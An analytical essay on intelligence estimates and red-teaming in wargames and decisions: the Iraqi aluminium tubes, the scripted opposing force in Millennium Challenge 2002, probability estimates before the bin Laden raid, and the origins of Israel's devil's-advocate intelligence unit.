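| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets that need precise tubes | Rockets, with needlessly strict specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq hid its nuclear programme before 1991 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Engineers could adapt the tubes for centrifuges | Fits | Fits | Fits |
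| Size and alloy match the rockets Iraq declared in 1996 | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Iraq took little care to hide the purchase | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Energy's experts think the tubes suit centrifuges poorly | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Army experts think the specifications too strict for rockets | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| **Number of conflicts** | **3** | **1** | **0** |

The first two rows fit every explanation, so they cannot help anyone choose between them, yet the CIA's case relied heavily on both.

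The totals are less reliable. Energy's experts judged the tubes partly by their dimensions, so the third and fifth rows overlap, and counting both exaggerates the case against centrifuges. The last column also relies on hindsight. After the war, investigators concluded that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications partly because they feared their boss and wanted to look effective, an explanation that few analysts in Washington would have thought to list. Someone determined to believe the tubes were for centrifuges could also add a fourth explanation, that Iraq disguised them as rocket parts. Iraq would then have chosen a rocket's dimensions and bought the tubes openly as part of the disguise, leaving only one conflict with the evidence, the same number as for rockets that need precise tubes.

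Experimenters have since tested whether the method makes analysts more accurate. In this case, it would mainly have shown analysts which fact to check first. The only evidence against the ordinary-rocket explanation is the Army experts' opinion in the sixth row. They later admitted to the commission that they had given it without knowing the specifications of Iraq's existing rocket, the Italian rocket it was copied from, or comparable American ones.

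## Millennium Challenge 2002 and the scripted opponent

A few weeks before the intelligence agencies began their estimate of Iraq's weapons, the US military ran Millennium Challenge 2002, its largest experiment to date. It lasted from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and cost about $250 million, including two years of preparation. It involved 13,500 people at 17 computer sites and nine training areas, where real troops manoeuvred. Congress had ordered the experiment, and Joint Forces Command, a headquarters in Virginia that worked on how the services fight together, designed and ran it.

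The scenario was set in 2007. A rogue general controlled more than half of a country on the Persian Gulf, and an American force, called Blue, had to defeat him. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue and commanded the opposing force (OPFOR), called Red. On 12 August, three days before the exercise ended, he wrote a report on how the organisers had restricted him, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon released it in 2024, with parts blacked out, eleven years after the researcher Nate Jones asked for it, and it is now available from the National Security Archive. Van Riper was a party to the dispute, but he quoted the control group's messages at length, with dates and times, so readers don't have to take his word for much of his case.

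### A test the concept could not fail

The experiment focused on "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information and closer cooperation would let American forces shorten wars from months to weeks. Two other ideas supported it. Effects-based operations meant using every tool of government, from diplomacy to bombing, to push an enemy towards a chosen behaviour. Operational net assessment combined the files of separate intelligence agencies so that Blue's staff could predict the effects of each action.

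Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, said afterwards that he always wanted a concept to fail and worked hard to make it fail. However, the analysis plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of rapid decisive operations, and did not list rejection.

Van Riper had complained about an earlier exercise, Unified Vision 2001. Joint Forces Command told Congress that the exercise had corroborated effects-based operations, which he said was untrue. According to War on the Rocks, he was promised "a free play and honest exercise" the next year. Shortly before Millennium Challenge began, General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told reporters that Red was very determined, that the exercise was free play, and that Red could win.

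The organisers had also ignored the results of a rehearsal in which Van Riper's team played against Blue, though those results should have alarmed them, according to War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*.

### The strike on the fleet

On 25 July, Blue gave the rogue general until 10 a.m. on 27 July, Virginia time, to meet eight demands. Van Riper tried twice to open talks and failed. The United States had recently announced a policy of pre-emptive attack, and a second group of amphibious ships was entering the Gulf. Van Riper concluded that Blue was about to attack and decided to strike first.

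He assumed that the Americans could intercept almost anything he sent electronically, so he used couriers for his most sensitive orders, and his control towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights. On 26 July he rehearsed the attack over land with about two thirds of the aircraft he meant to use. Blue did not react, although its analysts had written on 15 July that Red's training over water was consistent with practising a simultaneous surface and air strike on an important American ship.

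The attack, apparently on 27 July, overwhelmed the fleet. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, puts the losses at nineteen ships in ten minutes, including the aircraft carrier. A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience in surface warfare also assessed the damage ship by ship. The censors removed his total, but his losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The control group ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that it arrived at this figure by working out the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". (A JTF is a joint task force.)

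A software fault kept Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, but it explains very little of the difference. When the naval officer recalculated the losses without any hits from those missiles, only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, no longer counted as lost.

Kernan raised two better objections at a press conference on 17 September, recorded in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Real ships taking part off the American coast had to stay in approved training lanes, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match them. This put the simulated fleet close to Red's shore, when the Navy would have preferred to keep it over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because they had started firing at airliners and merchant ships. A real fleet might therefore have lost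 fewer ships than the naval officer calculated, even after his correction. But it would not have been safe even over the horizon, because Red's coastal batteries included the C-802, a missile with a range of about 120 kilometres.

Cash, who could see both sides' positions, told the reporters that he had watched Blue's staff miss the coming attack while their commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, suspected it. Cash considered this a failure of operational net assessment. He was right, because the staff's failure did not depend on how many missiles hit, and better ship defences would not have helped them foresee the attack.

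The control group then "refloated" the fleet. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that if the first day's losses had stood, Blue would have spent the next thirteen days doing nothing. That was a good reason to start again, but the organisers could have done so without changing the number of ships lost, by recording the naval officer's count as the result of one game and then beginning a second with a fresh fleet. Jones reports that an umpire also defended the ruling as realistic, saying the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. If realism was the reason, the control group should have estimated how many ships a properly defended fleet would have lost, regardless of how many ships the schedule required.

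### Half of every day, and then the whole command

The control group had already barred Red from starting any significant attack between 21:00 and 09:00, except in response to one by Blue. The organisers did not have enough people to run the simulation around the clock. The control group rewrote the night rules on 28 July and again early on 29 July. Under the last version, Blue's land forces could start a fight at night but Red's could not.

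Later on 29 July, Van Riper lost control of his forces when the exercise director began giving instructions directly to the officer acting as Red's chief of staff. The director explained that Blue had "not set conditions" for its landings, meaning that Red's defences were still too strong. Real paratroopers and marines were about to make those landings at fixed times on American training areas, so Red's simulated defences had to be weak enough by then.

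A message sent at 4:10 that afternoon set out how to weaken Red's air defences. The surviving crews were to switch on their radars for thirteen hours and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". The control group would then spend two hours switching off any radars Blue had failed to destroy, so that the transport aircraft would have a clear route. A second message that evening reported that staff were "aligning numbers on the objectives" to set the balance of forces before the landings.

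Van Riper thought this restriction damaged the test more than any other. Blue was no longer fighting an enemy who could adapt and win.

### Sarin and the disputed islands

Also on 29 July, Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, the next day if Blue's troops invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused because this did not suit the personality the organisers had written for the rogue general. Van Riper replied that the profile clearly had him using chemical weapons in exactly those circumstances. On 1 August, the officer now running Red asked again. This time the control group said the exercise was classified only as secret and Blue's response would need a higher classification. On 3 August, Blue's senior adviser took control of where Red kept its chemical weapons.

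The third reason Kernan gave the reporters was that the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In a real war, Blue would have waited for the contamination to clear or landed somewhere else, but the live troops could do neither. This is the most convincing explanation, but it covers only those 36 hours, and the ban lasted for the rest of the exercise.

On 5 August, Blue's planners found that they could not gather enough troops to attack four disputed islands. The control group told Red to script a surrender on two of them, so Blue would need to attack only the other two. Van Riper saw three possible reasons for Blue's difficulty: the designers had made Red too strong, net assessment had failed to show Blue where to concentrate its forces, or the computers had left Red with troops it should have lost. The second reason would have been evidence against the concept, but the scripted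 surrender allowed the exercise to continue without anyone determining which reason was correct.

Van Riper graded the restrictions by how much each would distort any judgement of the concepts. These are his views of the most important ones:

| Restriction | The organisers' reason | Harm to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's first ships and troops reach the Gulf unopposed | Blue could not revise its orders before play began | Moderate |
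| Red may not begin major attacks at night | Too few staff | Significant |
| Only four ships count as destroyed | Blue needed the rest to continue | Results differ from those of the simulation |
| The exercise director takes over Red's forces | Live landings had to go ahead | Very significant |
| Red may not use chemical weapons | Wrong personality, then secrecy | Significant |
| Two islands surrender | Blue could not attack all four | Moderate alone, very significant with the other scripting |

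He considered some inconveniences minor problems rather than proof of bad faith, including the game's pro-American news service and the unexpected appearance of British, Australian and Canadian warships.

### What the organisers could fairly say

Kernan's general defence was that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. The organisers wanted to see whether headquarters could plan and communicate in new ways, and they sometimes forced a crisis to do so. In one case they ordered a risky raid more to learn how quickly Bell could plan it than whether he would win. A scripted enemy can be good enough for this purpose. Bell planned his landings from a transport aircraft while in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders, and he lost communications for only about fifteen minutes. How well the radio links worked did not depend on whether Red's radars were on.

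But the experiment was also supposed to assess whether rapid decisive operations could beat an enemy, and a scripted enemy is useless for that. Combining the two purposes with a live exercise caused much of the trouble. The paratroopers had to jump at a scheduled time, so Blue had to be winning by then. Kernan told reporters that he would rather test concepts by simulation, because a team can stop a simulation, change something and run it again.

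Van Riper also saw only one side of the game. He complained that Blue's propaganda hardly existed, but members of the control group later told him that Blue had produced plenty and nobody had passed it on to Red. Cash said Blue had weakened the rogue's support by attacking his finances and oil income. Van Riper's statement that he saw only military force is therefore good evidence of what reached him, but not of everything Blue tried.

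The two sides were closer on some of the results than the newspaper coverage suggested. Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward: a permanent core staff for joint headquarters and a group to coordinate with civilian agencies. He believed in effects-based operations and net assessment, but said that neither was ready. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* concedes that the organisers restricted Red to the point of scripting the end state, which ensured a Blue victory. According to Jones, the command did not release the 752-page report until 2012, and described the loss of the carrier group in it as only "moderately unsuccessful".

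Despite this help, Blue's victory is hard to call rapid or decisive. Van Riper points out that Blue needed 23 days to bring in its forces and begin its offensive, and that Red still held the southern mainland at the end.

### The speedboat legend

In most retellings, explosive-laden speedboats sink the fleet. Slate's *How Do the Pentagon's “War Games” Work?* told the story this way in 2002. In Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a barrage of missiles blinds the fleet's radar and the speedboats then destroy nineteen ships. Van Riper contradicts this in his report, where he says that small boats, pirates, mini-submarines and captured freighters all had minimal effects. A reporter questioning Kernan said that Van Riper had blamed most of the losses on cruise missiles. This makes the lesson more worrying, because a navy can keep small boats at a distance more easily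 than it can stop a large salvo of missiles.

The numbers vary too. OODA Loop, summarising an article in a defence newsletter, says that Van Riper attacked a fleet of 16 ships, while Jones says he sank 19. The naval officer's list distinguished between ships destroyed and ships out of action, which may account for some of the confusion. Task & Purpose also gives 20,000 casualties, but no such figure appears in the readable parts of Van Riper's report.

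Van Riper gave up command, but by his own account the exercise director had already taken over his forces. Although he is also commonly said to have resigned in protest, he stayed on as an adviser and so was able to document events in August.

The exercise probably did more to preserve existing beliefs about the new way of war than to create new ones. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times claims that the United States invaded Iraq on the basis of a report vindicating that approach. There was some connection, since Jones found that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had asked Kernan what the military should apply to Iraq from the exercise. But Rumsfeld was already pressing for a smaller invasion force, and Kernan had said publicly that important parts of the new approach were not ready.

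### Five faults to look for

The five faults below matter when a wargame or exercise is meant to test a plan. Millennium Challenge had all of them, and each has also occurred elsewhere.

- *Compliant opponent.* The enemy does what the plan needs him to do, usually because an umpire has told him to. Red's crews turned on their radars so that Blue could bomb them. The scripted enemy in Guyer and colleagues' corps method is a milder case.

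- *Protected result.* The organisers will not let play change an outcome because later events depend on it. Blue's landings had to succeed because real troops were already on their way. In Unified Vision 2001, the umpires told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed his buried ballistic missiles, although Blue did not know where they were. War on the Rocks explains that the organisers simply assumed future American sensors would be good enough to deal with them.

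- *Reset without record.* The organisers undo a disaster and then let the revised version stand as the result. The control group's four sunken ships replaced a much longer list, which the public did not see until 2024. Ugaki's revival of the carrier *Kaga* in 1942 is an earlier example.

- *Opponent modelled on oneself.* This is mirroring on the part of the people running the game. Some of the control group's staff believed that once Blue had bombed Red's communications centres, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper was using couriers, and Blue's own database contained information about this. It took detailed briefings to change the staff's minds. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Lieutenant General William Wallace, the Army's senior field commander there, told reporters that the enemy was a bit different from the one his forces had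 wargamed against. He was referring to paramilitary fighters, whose presence the Americans knew about but whose tactics they had not foreseen. His remark fits this fault, although it does not show why the wargames had missed those tactics.

- *Conclusions drawn from scripted events.* Somebody cites as evidence an outcome that the organisers arranged. On 1 August, Bell presented a planned special-forces operation as a sign of what net assessment could do. According to Van Riper, the information behind it had come straight from the control group, whose staff later worked backwards to connect it to the database. Cash seems to have described the same operation to reporters in September, as a case in which net assessment had persuaded a sceptical commander. The command's claim that Unified Vision had corroborated effects-based operations is an earlier example, if Van Riper was right about that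 exercise.

The claims about air power in Millennium Challenge may have the same problem. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who commanded Blue's air forces, credits stealth aircraft with getting inside the enemy's air defences to "kick down the door". If he was including strikes from 29 July onward, some of those defences had their radars on because the control group had ordered it. Blue's success against ballistic missiles is even weaker evidence, because its ships fired 67 more interceptors than the Navy would have owned in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

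## Estimating whether bin Laden was in Abbottabad, 2011

Nine years after the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, American intelligence officers again had to judge a circumstantial case, and this time they expressed their uncertainty in numbers. In August 2010, CIA officers told the agency's director, Leon Panetta, that they had followed a courier who had once worked for Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, to a large walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan.

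Michael Morell, Panetta's deputy, later described the evidence in CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid*. The courier and his brother had paid cash for the property but had no jobs. The compound had no telephone or internet, the residents burned their rubbish, and a wall blocked the view from the third-floor terrace. A third family living there never went out and resembled what the CIA expected bin Laden's family to look like by then. Analysts often saw a man they called "the pacer" walking in the grounds, but could not identify him. No informant had seen bin Laden there.

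### The estimates

In March 2011 President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was in the compound. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) takes their answers from Mark Bowden's book *The Finish*. The CIA officer who led the search said 95 per cent and Morell said 60. Most people said about 80, but some said as low as 40 or even 30.

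Other accounts give different figures. According to a profile in Kompas (2011), an Indonesian newspaper, the lead analyst's estimate went no higher than 80 per cent. Zenko, in *Osama Bin Laden's Death*, writes that Panetta's estimate was 60 to 80 per cent and that other CIA officers thought the odds were no better than even. Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, put the chance at about 40 per cent in one White House meeting, according to Bob Woodward's reporting, quoted by the blog Emptywheel (2011).

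Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion". He settled on odds of 50/50, although he told a television interviewer a week after the raid that it had been "a 55/45 situation".

### Who was on the late red team?

A red team reviewed the evidence in the last week of April, a few days before the raid. Accounts differ on who set it up. Hickok (2014), in *The Decision in Favor of Operation Neptune Spear*, writes that the CIA decided on 25 April to give a hand-picked group of analysts 48 hours to review the evidence. Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the raid, recalls in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that Obama asked Leiter to review the CIA's work. The Associated Press (2011), reporting on a documentary, says that Obama himself convened a group of terrorism experts.

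Morell describes two CIA reviews, without giving dates. In one, the analysts working on the case looked for other explanations that fitted the facts, such as a drug dealer. In the other, the head of the agency's counterterrorism centre showed the intelligence to four analysts he trusted from outside the centre. They thought bin Laden was in Abbottabad, but were less confident than the analysts who had been following him. A HuffPost review of Peter Bergen's book *Manhunt* adds that CIA analysts had orders to argue the opposite case, and that other agencies sent people to do red-team assessments.

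There were probably several reviews, which people have since confused with one another. The planners kept almost no written records, and McRaven has warned that he may misremember the sequence.

The accounts agree better on the late team's estimate. Both Hickok and McRaven give a range of 40 to 60 per cent. According to Hickok, the team considered three alternatives to the CIA's view:

- The compound was bin Laden's, but he was not living there at the time.
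- It belonged to al-Qaeda, but a different leader lived there.
- The courier had left al-Qaeda and was working for a criminal.

The team found the first of these the most convincing. The Associated Press reports that the team's main doubt was whether bin Laden would have risked so many visitors. The criminal explanation was the weakest alternative, because the CIA had intelligence that Morell says made it "absolutely clear" that the courier still worked for al-Qaeda. Anyone who believed bin Laden was away also had to explain who the pacer was.

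### Two urns and an average

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama's confusion was avoidable, because a range of probabilities always implies a single number when someone has to choose between options. They define probability as how strongly a person believes something, and measure it by asking which bet the person would rather take.

Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two urns. One urn has 40 red marbles in every hundred and the other has 80, but you can't tell which is which. You are equally likely to pick either urn, so your chance of drawing red is ½ × 40 + ½ × 80, or 60 per cent. If you treat the chance as 50 per cent, you are giving the first urn extra weight without any reason to favour it. If you think the 80 is twice as credible as the 40, that is like choosing at random among two urns with 80 red marbles and one with 40, which gives 67 per cent.

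The width of the range makes no difference to this calculation. "Between 50 and 70 per cent" and "between 20 and 100 per cent" both imply an estimate of 60 per cent if no value in either range is more plausible than the others. Most people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, so they lower an estimate when they are unsure of it. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a mistake. A president who fears a failed raid should treat failure as a very bad outcome, rather than pretend that bin Laden is less likely to be there.

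They apply the same method to the advisers. If the estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent are equally credible, the president should average them, which gives 69 per cent. Obama's estimate of 50 per cent was well below that. To reach it, he would have had to give the 40 per cent estimate about three quarters of the weight and divide the rest equally among the others.

In WUSF's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*, former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack objects to using such numbers because, he says, a figure like 67 per cent suggests that analysts know more than they do. But when an analyst says "likely" instead, the listener has to guess how likely the analyst thinks it is. A better objection is that a single number doesn't show why analysts disagree. The programme's interviewer said that as president he would want to know who had given the low estimate,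 and Friedman agreed that he should ask. Friedman's model briefing therefore included both the range and a combined figure.

### How firm is 69?

The average in Friedman and Zeckhauser's example depends on choices that are less natural than the example makes them seem. It gives the four estimates equal weight, although most people in the room were near 80 percent. It also depends on which estimates are used. If the lead analyst said 80 percent rather than 95, the average falls to 65. If instead the lowest estimate was 30 percent rather than 40, the average falls to 66.

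Averaging log-odds instead gives a different result, because estimates near 0 or 100 per cent have more influence. Going from 80 to 95 per cent, for example, raises the odds almost fivefold, from 4:1 to 19:1. The odds for the four estimates are 2/3, 3/2, 4 and 19. Averaging their logarithms is equivalent to taking the fourth root of their product, 76, which gives odds of about 2.95, or a 75 per cent chance. The urns support the simple average if exactly one adviser has the right number and nobody knows which, but they do not show that it is the best way to combine estimates from people who may all be partly right.

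A second reason to depart from the average is that analysts may know different things. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5 per cent chance that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 per cent. The other learns of large air exercises and raises it to 40 per cent. The right combined figure is probably above 40 per cent, because neither analyst has accounted for the other's discovery. If the discoveries are independent signs of war, the first multiplies the odds by about 8 and the second by about 13, and together they raise the chance from 5 per cent to 84 per cent.

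Obama's advisers, however, were all looking at the same intelligence, according to Morell, who said they differed because of their past experience. His own experience included the 2002 Iraq estimate, which had made him cautious. Because the advisers had the same intelligence, a second adviser's estimate of 80 per cent added no new evidence, and agreement among several of them was not a reason to raise the combined estimate above 80.

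An average also cannot correct a mistake that all the analysts share, and the SIGMA games had the same weakness. The agencies had made such mistakes about Iraq, so Obama could reasonably have set his estimate below his advisers' average. But he would have needed a reason to choose 50 rather than 60, and Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that people often say 50/50 when a question is merely complicated.

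### Biased by design, or asked to look again?

Friedman and Zeckhauser would give less weight to the lowest estimate, 40 percent, because they say it came from a red team told to be sceptical. Leaving it out raises the average to 78 percent. Giving it half the weight of each of the others produces an average of 73 percent.

If a devil's advocate is assigned to argue that bin Laden is absent, his estimate of 40 per cent may reflect the assignment rather than what he believes. His arguments can still be good, and the president can judge them without relying on the estimate.

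But this may not describe the people who gave the low estimates. The figures of 40 and 30 percent were already under discussion in March, a month before the late red team met, so they must have come from somebody else. The late team had to think of alternative explanations, but according to Hickok each member then gave a separate estimate of the chance that bin Laden was there. The four analysts Morell describes had simply looked at the intelligence and said what they thought. Their estimates were second opinions and deserve as much weight as any other informed opinion.

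If the red team was giving its real view, averaging the estimates, as Friedman and Zeckhauser do, also gives a different result. The midpoint of the team's 40 to 60 percent range is 50, and averaging that with 60, 80 and 95 gives 71 percent. Obama's 50/50 matched that midpoint. According to Hickok, he said it at the final meeting on 28 April, where he also heard the team's results, so he may have adopted its estimate rather than defaulted to even odds.

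A reviewer who spends 48 hours on a case will miss things known to the people who spent months on it, but those people may have become attached to their conclusion. Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that some colleagues suspected the lead analyst of noticing mainly what supported his view, and that he may have given a high estimate to push Obama into acting. Morell, according to Friedman, told Obama that he was deliberately making his own estimate a little low. If the president discounts the red team's estimate for leaning one way, he should also consider lowering the lead analyst's and raising Morell's. How much to discount a reviewer's objection depends on how often that reviewer objects when the original judgement is right, and nobody had such a record for these reviewers.

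### When would the number have changed the decision?

Let *p* be the chance that bin Laden is in the compound. Let *G* be the gain from a raid if he is there, and *L* the loss if he is not, both compared with doing nothing. The raid is worth ordering if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If the loss from being wrong would be as large as the gain from being right, the president should act when the chance that bin Laden is there is above 50 per cent. If the loss would be twice as large, the chance must be above about 67 per cent. The table shows what three estimates would have implied: Obama's 50 per cent, the simple average, and the average without the 40 per cent estimate.

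| Loss compared with gain | Act above | At 50 | At 69 | At 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% | Raid | Raid | Raid |
| Equal | 50% | Toss-up | Raid | Raid |
| Twice as large | 67% | No raid | Raid | Raid |
| Three times as large | 75% | No raid | No raid | Raid |
| Four times as large | 80% | No raid | No raid | No raid |

In the top row, a president could have ignored the disagreement between estimates of 40 and 95 percent, because even the red team's lowest figure was high enough to justify acting. The choice of averaging method matters only near the bottom of the table. If the loss was three times the gain, the simple average is below the threshold for acting, the average without the 40 is above it, and the log-odds average of 75 percent is almost exactly at it.

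Obama ordered the raid while saying that the chance was 50/50. If he meant it, he must have thought that the harm from a failed search would be smaller than the benefit of killing or capturing bin Laden. He later said it was worth "taking a shot". In that case, raising the estimate from 50 to 69 percent would have made him more comfortable without changing his decision, though it could have changed the advice of someone more worried about the losses.

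The advisers disagreed about whether a raid was worth the risks. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates worried that Pakistan would respond by closing the supply route to American troops in Afghanistan. Vice President Joe Biden wanted more certainty that bin Laden was there and also feared for relations with Pakistan. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton listed similar risks but concluded that the chance was worth taking. Hickok thinks the real controversy at the final meeting was over these wider risks rather than the intelligence.

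The rule compares a raid with doing nothing, but Obama could also have waited or ordered a drone strike. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, preferred a drone strike, which would have risked fewer Americans but left no body to identify and no documents to collect.

### Would another month have helped?

Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts report, along with their estimate, how far new information could shift it within a given period. They call this the estimate's responsiveness and argue that it should replace the usual labels of "low", "medium" and "high" confidence. Those labels describe the quality of the evidence but do not show whether a president should wait for more.

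They imagine three groups of analysts who all say 70 per cent today but expect different things to happen within a month. The last column of the table adds a value for waiting, based on three assumptions: finding bin Laden gains 100 points, raiding the compound when he is absent loses 100 points, and the president raids only if the chance that he is there is above 50 per cent. Raiding today is worth 70 − 30, or 40 points, for all three groups.

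| Prospect | Possible estimates in a month | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Little left to learn | 60, 70 or 80, equally likely | 40 |
| Small shifts | 80 (a 75% chance), 50 (20%) or 0 (5%) | 45 |
| Possible proof | 100 (a 35% chance), 70 (50%) or 0 (15%) | 55 |

Each set of future estimates must average 70, the current estimate, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise next month would have a reason to raise it now.

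If there is little left to learn, waiting gains nothing, because the president would order the raid whether the probability that bin Laden is there were 60, 70 or 80 per cent. If proof may be on the way, waiting gives him a 15 per cent chance of avoiding a pointless raid, which is worth 15 points. But bin Laden might hear of the surveillance and leave. If his departure would make the operation worthless, waiting for proof is worthwhile only while the chance of losing him is below about 27 per cent. For the small shifts, the limit is 11 per cent.

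The answer also depends on how confident the president must be to order a raid. A president who needed 75 per cent would not raid at 70 per cent but would at 80, so even the first group's modest prospects would give him a reason to wait.

Obama received something close to this information in words. Panetta told him in April that the CIA probably had the best intelligence it could get. Nicholas Rasmussen, then a White House counterterrorism official, recalls that several more months might have produced more, but that a few weeks would not. The timing mattered because McRaven wanted a dark night, and his helicopters performed badly in hot air at Abbottabad's altitude. If the raid did not happen in the first half of May, it might have to wait four months for cooler weather. Several hundred government employees already knew about the compound, according to Zenko. On 25 April WikiLeaks published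 a secret memorandum that mentioned a bin Laden courier and a captured al-Qaeda leader's time in Abbottabad. The analysts needed to say how much more they could learn by September, and whether the secret would last that long.

### Testing the raid

Whether bin Laden was in the compound was a separate question from whether a team could get there and back. McRaven told CBS News that he thought the chance bin Laden was there was at least 60 per cent, but that this hardly affected his plan, because his men would get bin Laden if he was there and come home if he was not. Gates knew that in 1970 American troops had raided the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam and carried out the plan well, but the prisoners they had come to free were not there.

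The planners separately examined how Pakistan might react. Panetta said they had "red-teamed that issue to death" and were comfortable that the Pakistanis would not find out in time. Gates was less comfortable, because the compound was close to Pakistan's military academy and he thought troops could surround the Americans. McRaven had wondered whether his men, if trapped, could negotiate their way out by showing that they had bin Laden. Obama rejected this and told him to be ready to fight his way out. The planners then added helicopters and troops.

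Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official at the time, describes how the raid was planned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Lessons From History Series*. Planners asked what could go wrong and prepared a response to each problem. Gates feared losing a helicopter, as had happened in the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980, so the planners positioned two spares. The commandos rehearsed on a mock-up for about three weeks, including what to do if they landed outside the wall. McRaven also decided beforehand that the helicopters would turn back if Pakistan detected them before the halfway point, and continue if it detected them after three quarters of the flight.

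These preparations could change the decision without changing anyone's estimate of whether bin Laden was there. Suppose a successful raid gains 100 points, a failed one with bin Laden present loses 200, and a raid on the wrong house loses 80. If the team has an 80 per cent chance of success when he is there, *G* is 80 − 40, or 40, and the president needs *p* to be above 67 per cent. If spare helicopters raise the chance of success to 90 per cent, *G* becomes 70 and the threshold falls to 53 per cent. If a plan to leave quickly also reduces the loss from raiding the wrong house to 60, the threshold falls to 46 per cent, and the raid becomes a reasonable bet even if the chance that he is there is only 50 per cent.

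Gates opposed the raid at the final meeting. Flournoy and a colleague, Mike Vickers, then went through the plan with him again and explained how the planners had reduced the risks. He withdrew his objection, although nobody had given him new evidence about who lived in the compound.

On the night of 1 May, one of the helicopters lost lift over the compound and came down hard. According to Perry, in *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*, the rehearsals could not reproduce the temperature inside the walls. The planners had not foreseen the exact cause, but they had prepared for the loss of a helicopter, and a spare came in. Pakistan sent up fighter jets too late to catch the Americans, so the raid did not show whether the plan for fighting a way out would have worked.

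### Did the outcome prove the lead analyst right?

Bin Laden was there, and the commandos killed him. Kompas wrote that the lead analyst and his team had "guessed correctly", but a correct guess does not show that 95 per cent was the right level of confidence.

When an event happens, the forecast that gave it the highest probability always scores best. On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect, a 95 percent estimate that bin Laden was in Abbottabad scores 0.0025, Morell's 60 percent scores 0.16 and a 40 percent estimate scores 0.36. A claim of complete certainty would have scored better than all of them, although the evidence did not justify certainty.

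Finding bin Laden in the compound was fairly weak evidence for the most confident estimate, although his absence would have been strong evidence against it. Suppose that before the raid you thought the lead analyst's estimate of 95 per cent and a sceptic's 40 per cent were equally likely to be the right reading of the evidence. Bin Laden's presence was 95/40, or about 2.4, times as likely under the first reading as under the second, so finding him should raise your confidence in the lead analyst's estimate from 50 to 70 per cent. Not finding him should have lowered it to 8 per cent.

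To judge whether the lead analyst's 95 percent estimates were reliable, the CIA would need to check many such forecasts and see whether about 95 in every hundred came true. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that analysts seldom state probabilities in a form that anyone can score. Special operations troops had followed many other leads on bin Laden without finding him, including one that sent a helicopter to 14,200 feet in the Hindu Kush. Without the original estimates for those leads, no one can use those failures to judge how accurate the analysts' percentages were.

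John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, was very confident that the pacer was bin Laden. Even so, Morell remembers him telling a meeting in the last days before the raid that if bin Laden was not there, it would not be an intelligence failure.

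## Israel's devil's advocate unit, 1973 to 7 October 2023

Since the 1970s, Israel's Military Intelligence, the army's intelligence directorate, has had a permanent office whose job is to challenge the directorate's own estimates. In September 2023 the office's head disputed the prevailing view that Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, wanted quiet. On 7 October Hamas attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages.

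### The assumption of 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israeli intelligence officers had watched both armies mass on the borders and decided that the Egyptians were holding an exercise. They relied on a belief, which Israelis later called "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had bombers or missiles that could hit airfields deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Egypt did not yet have enough of those weapons, so war seemed unlikely on either front.

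The belief about Egypt was probably correct when the analysts adopted it. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat settled on a smaller war, in which his troops would cross the Suez Canal but stay within range of their own anti-aircraft missiles. He no longer needed the bombers, but the analysts kept treating their absence as a sign that Egypt would not attack. In the first days of October 1973, a lieutenant on the intelligence staff of Southern Command, which faced Egypt, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise was a cover for war, but his superior did not pass them on.

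The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In April 1974 the commission recommended removing the army's chief of staff and the head of Military Intelligence, among others. It also proposed an intelligence adviser for the prime minister, a research unit in the Mossad (the foreign intelligence service) and a stronger one in the Foreign Ministry, so that the prime minister would hear from more than one set of analysts.

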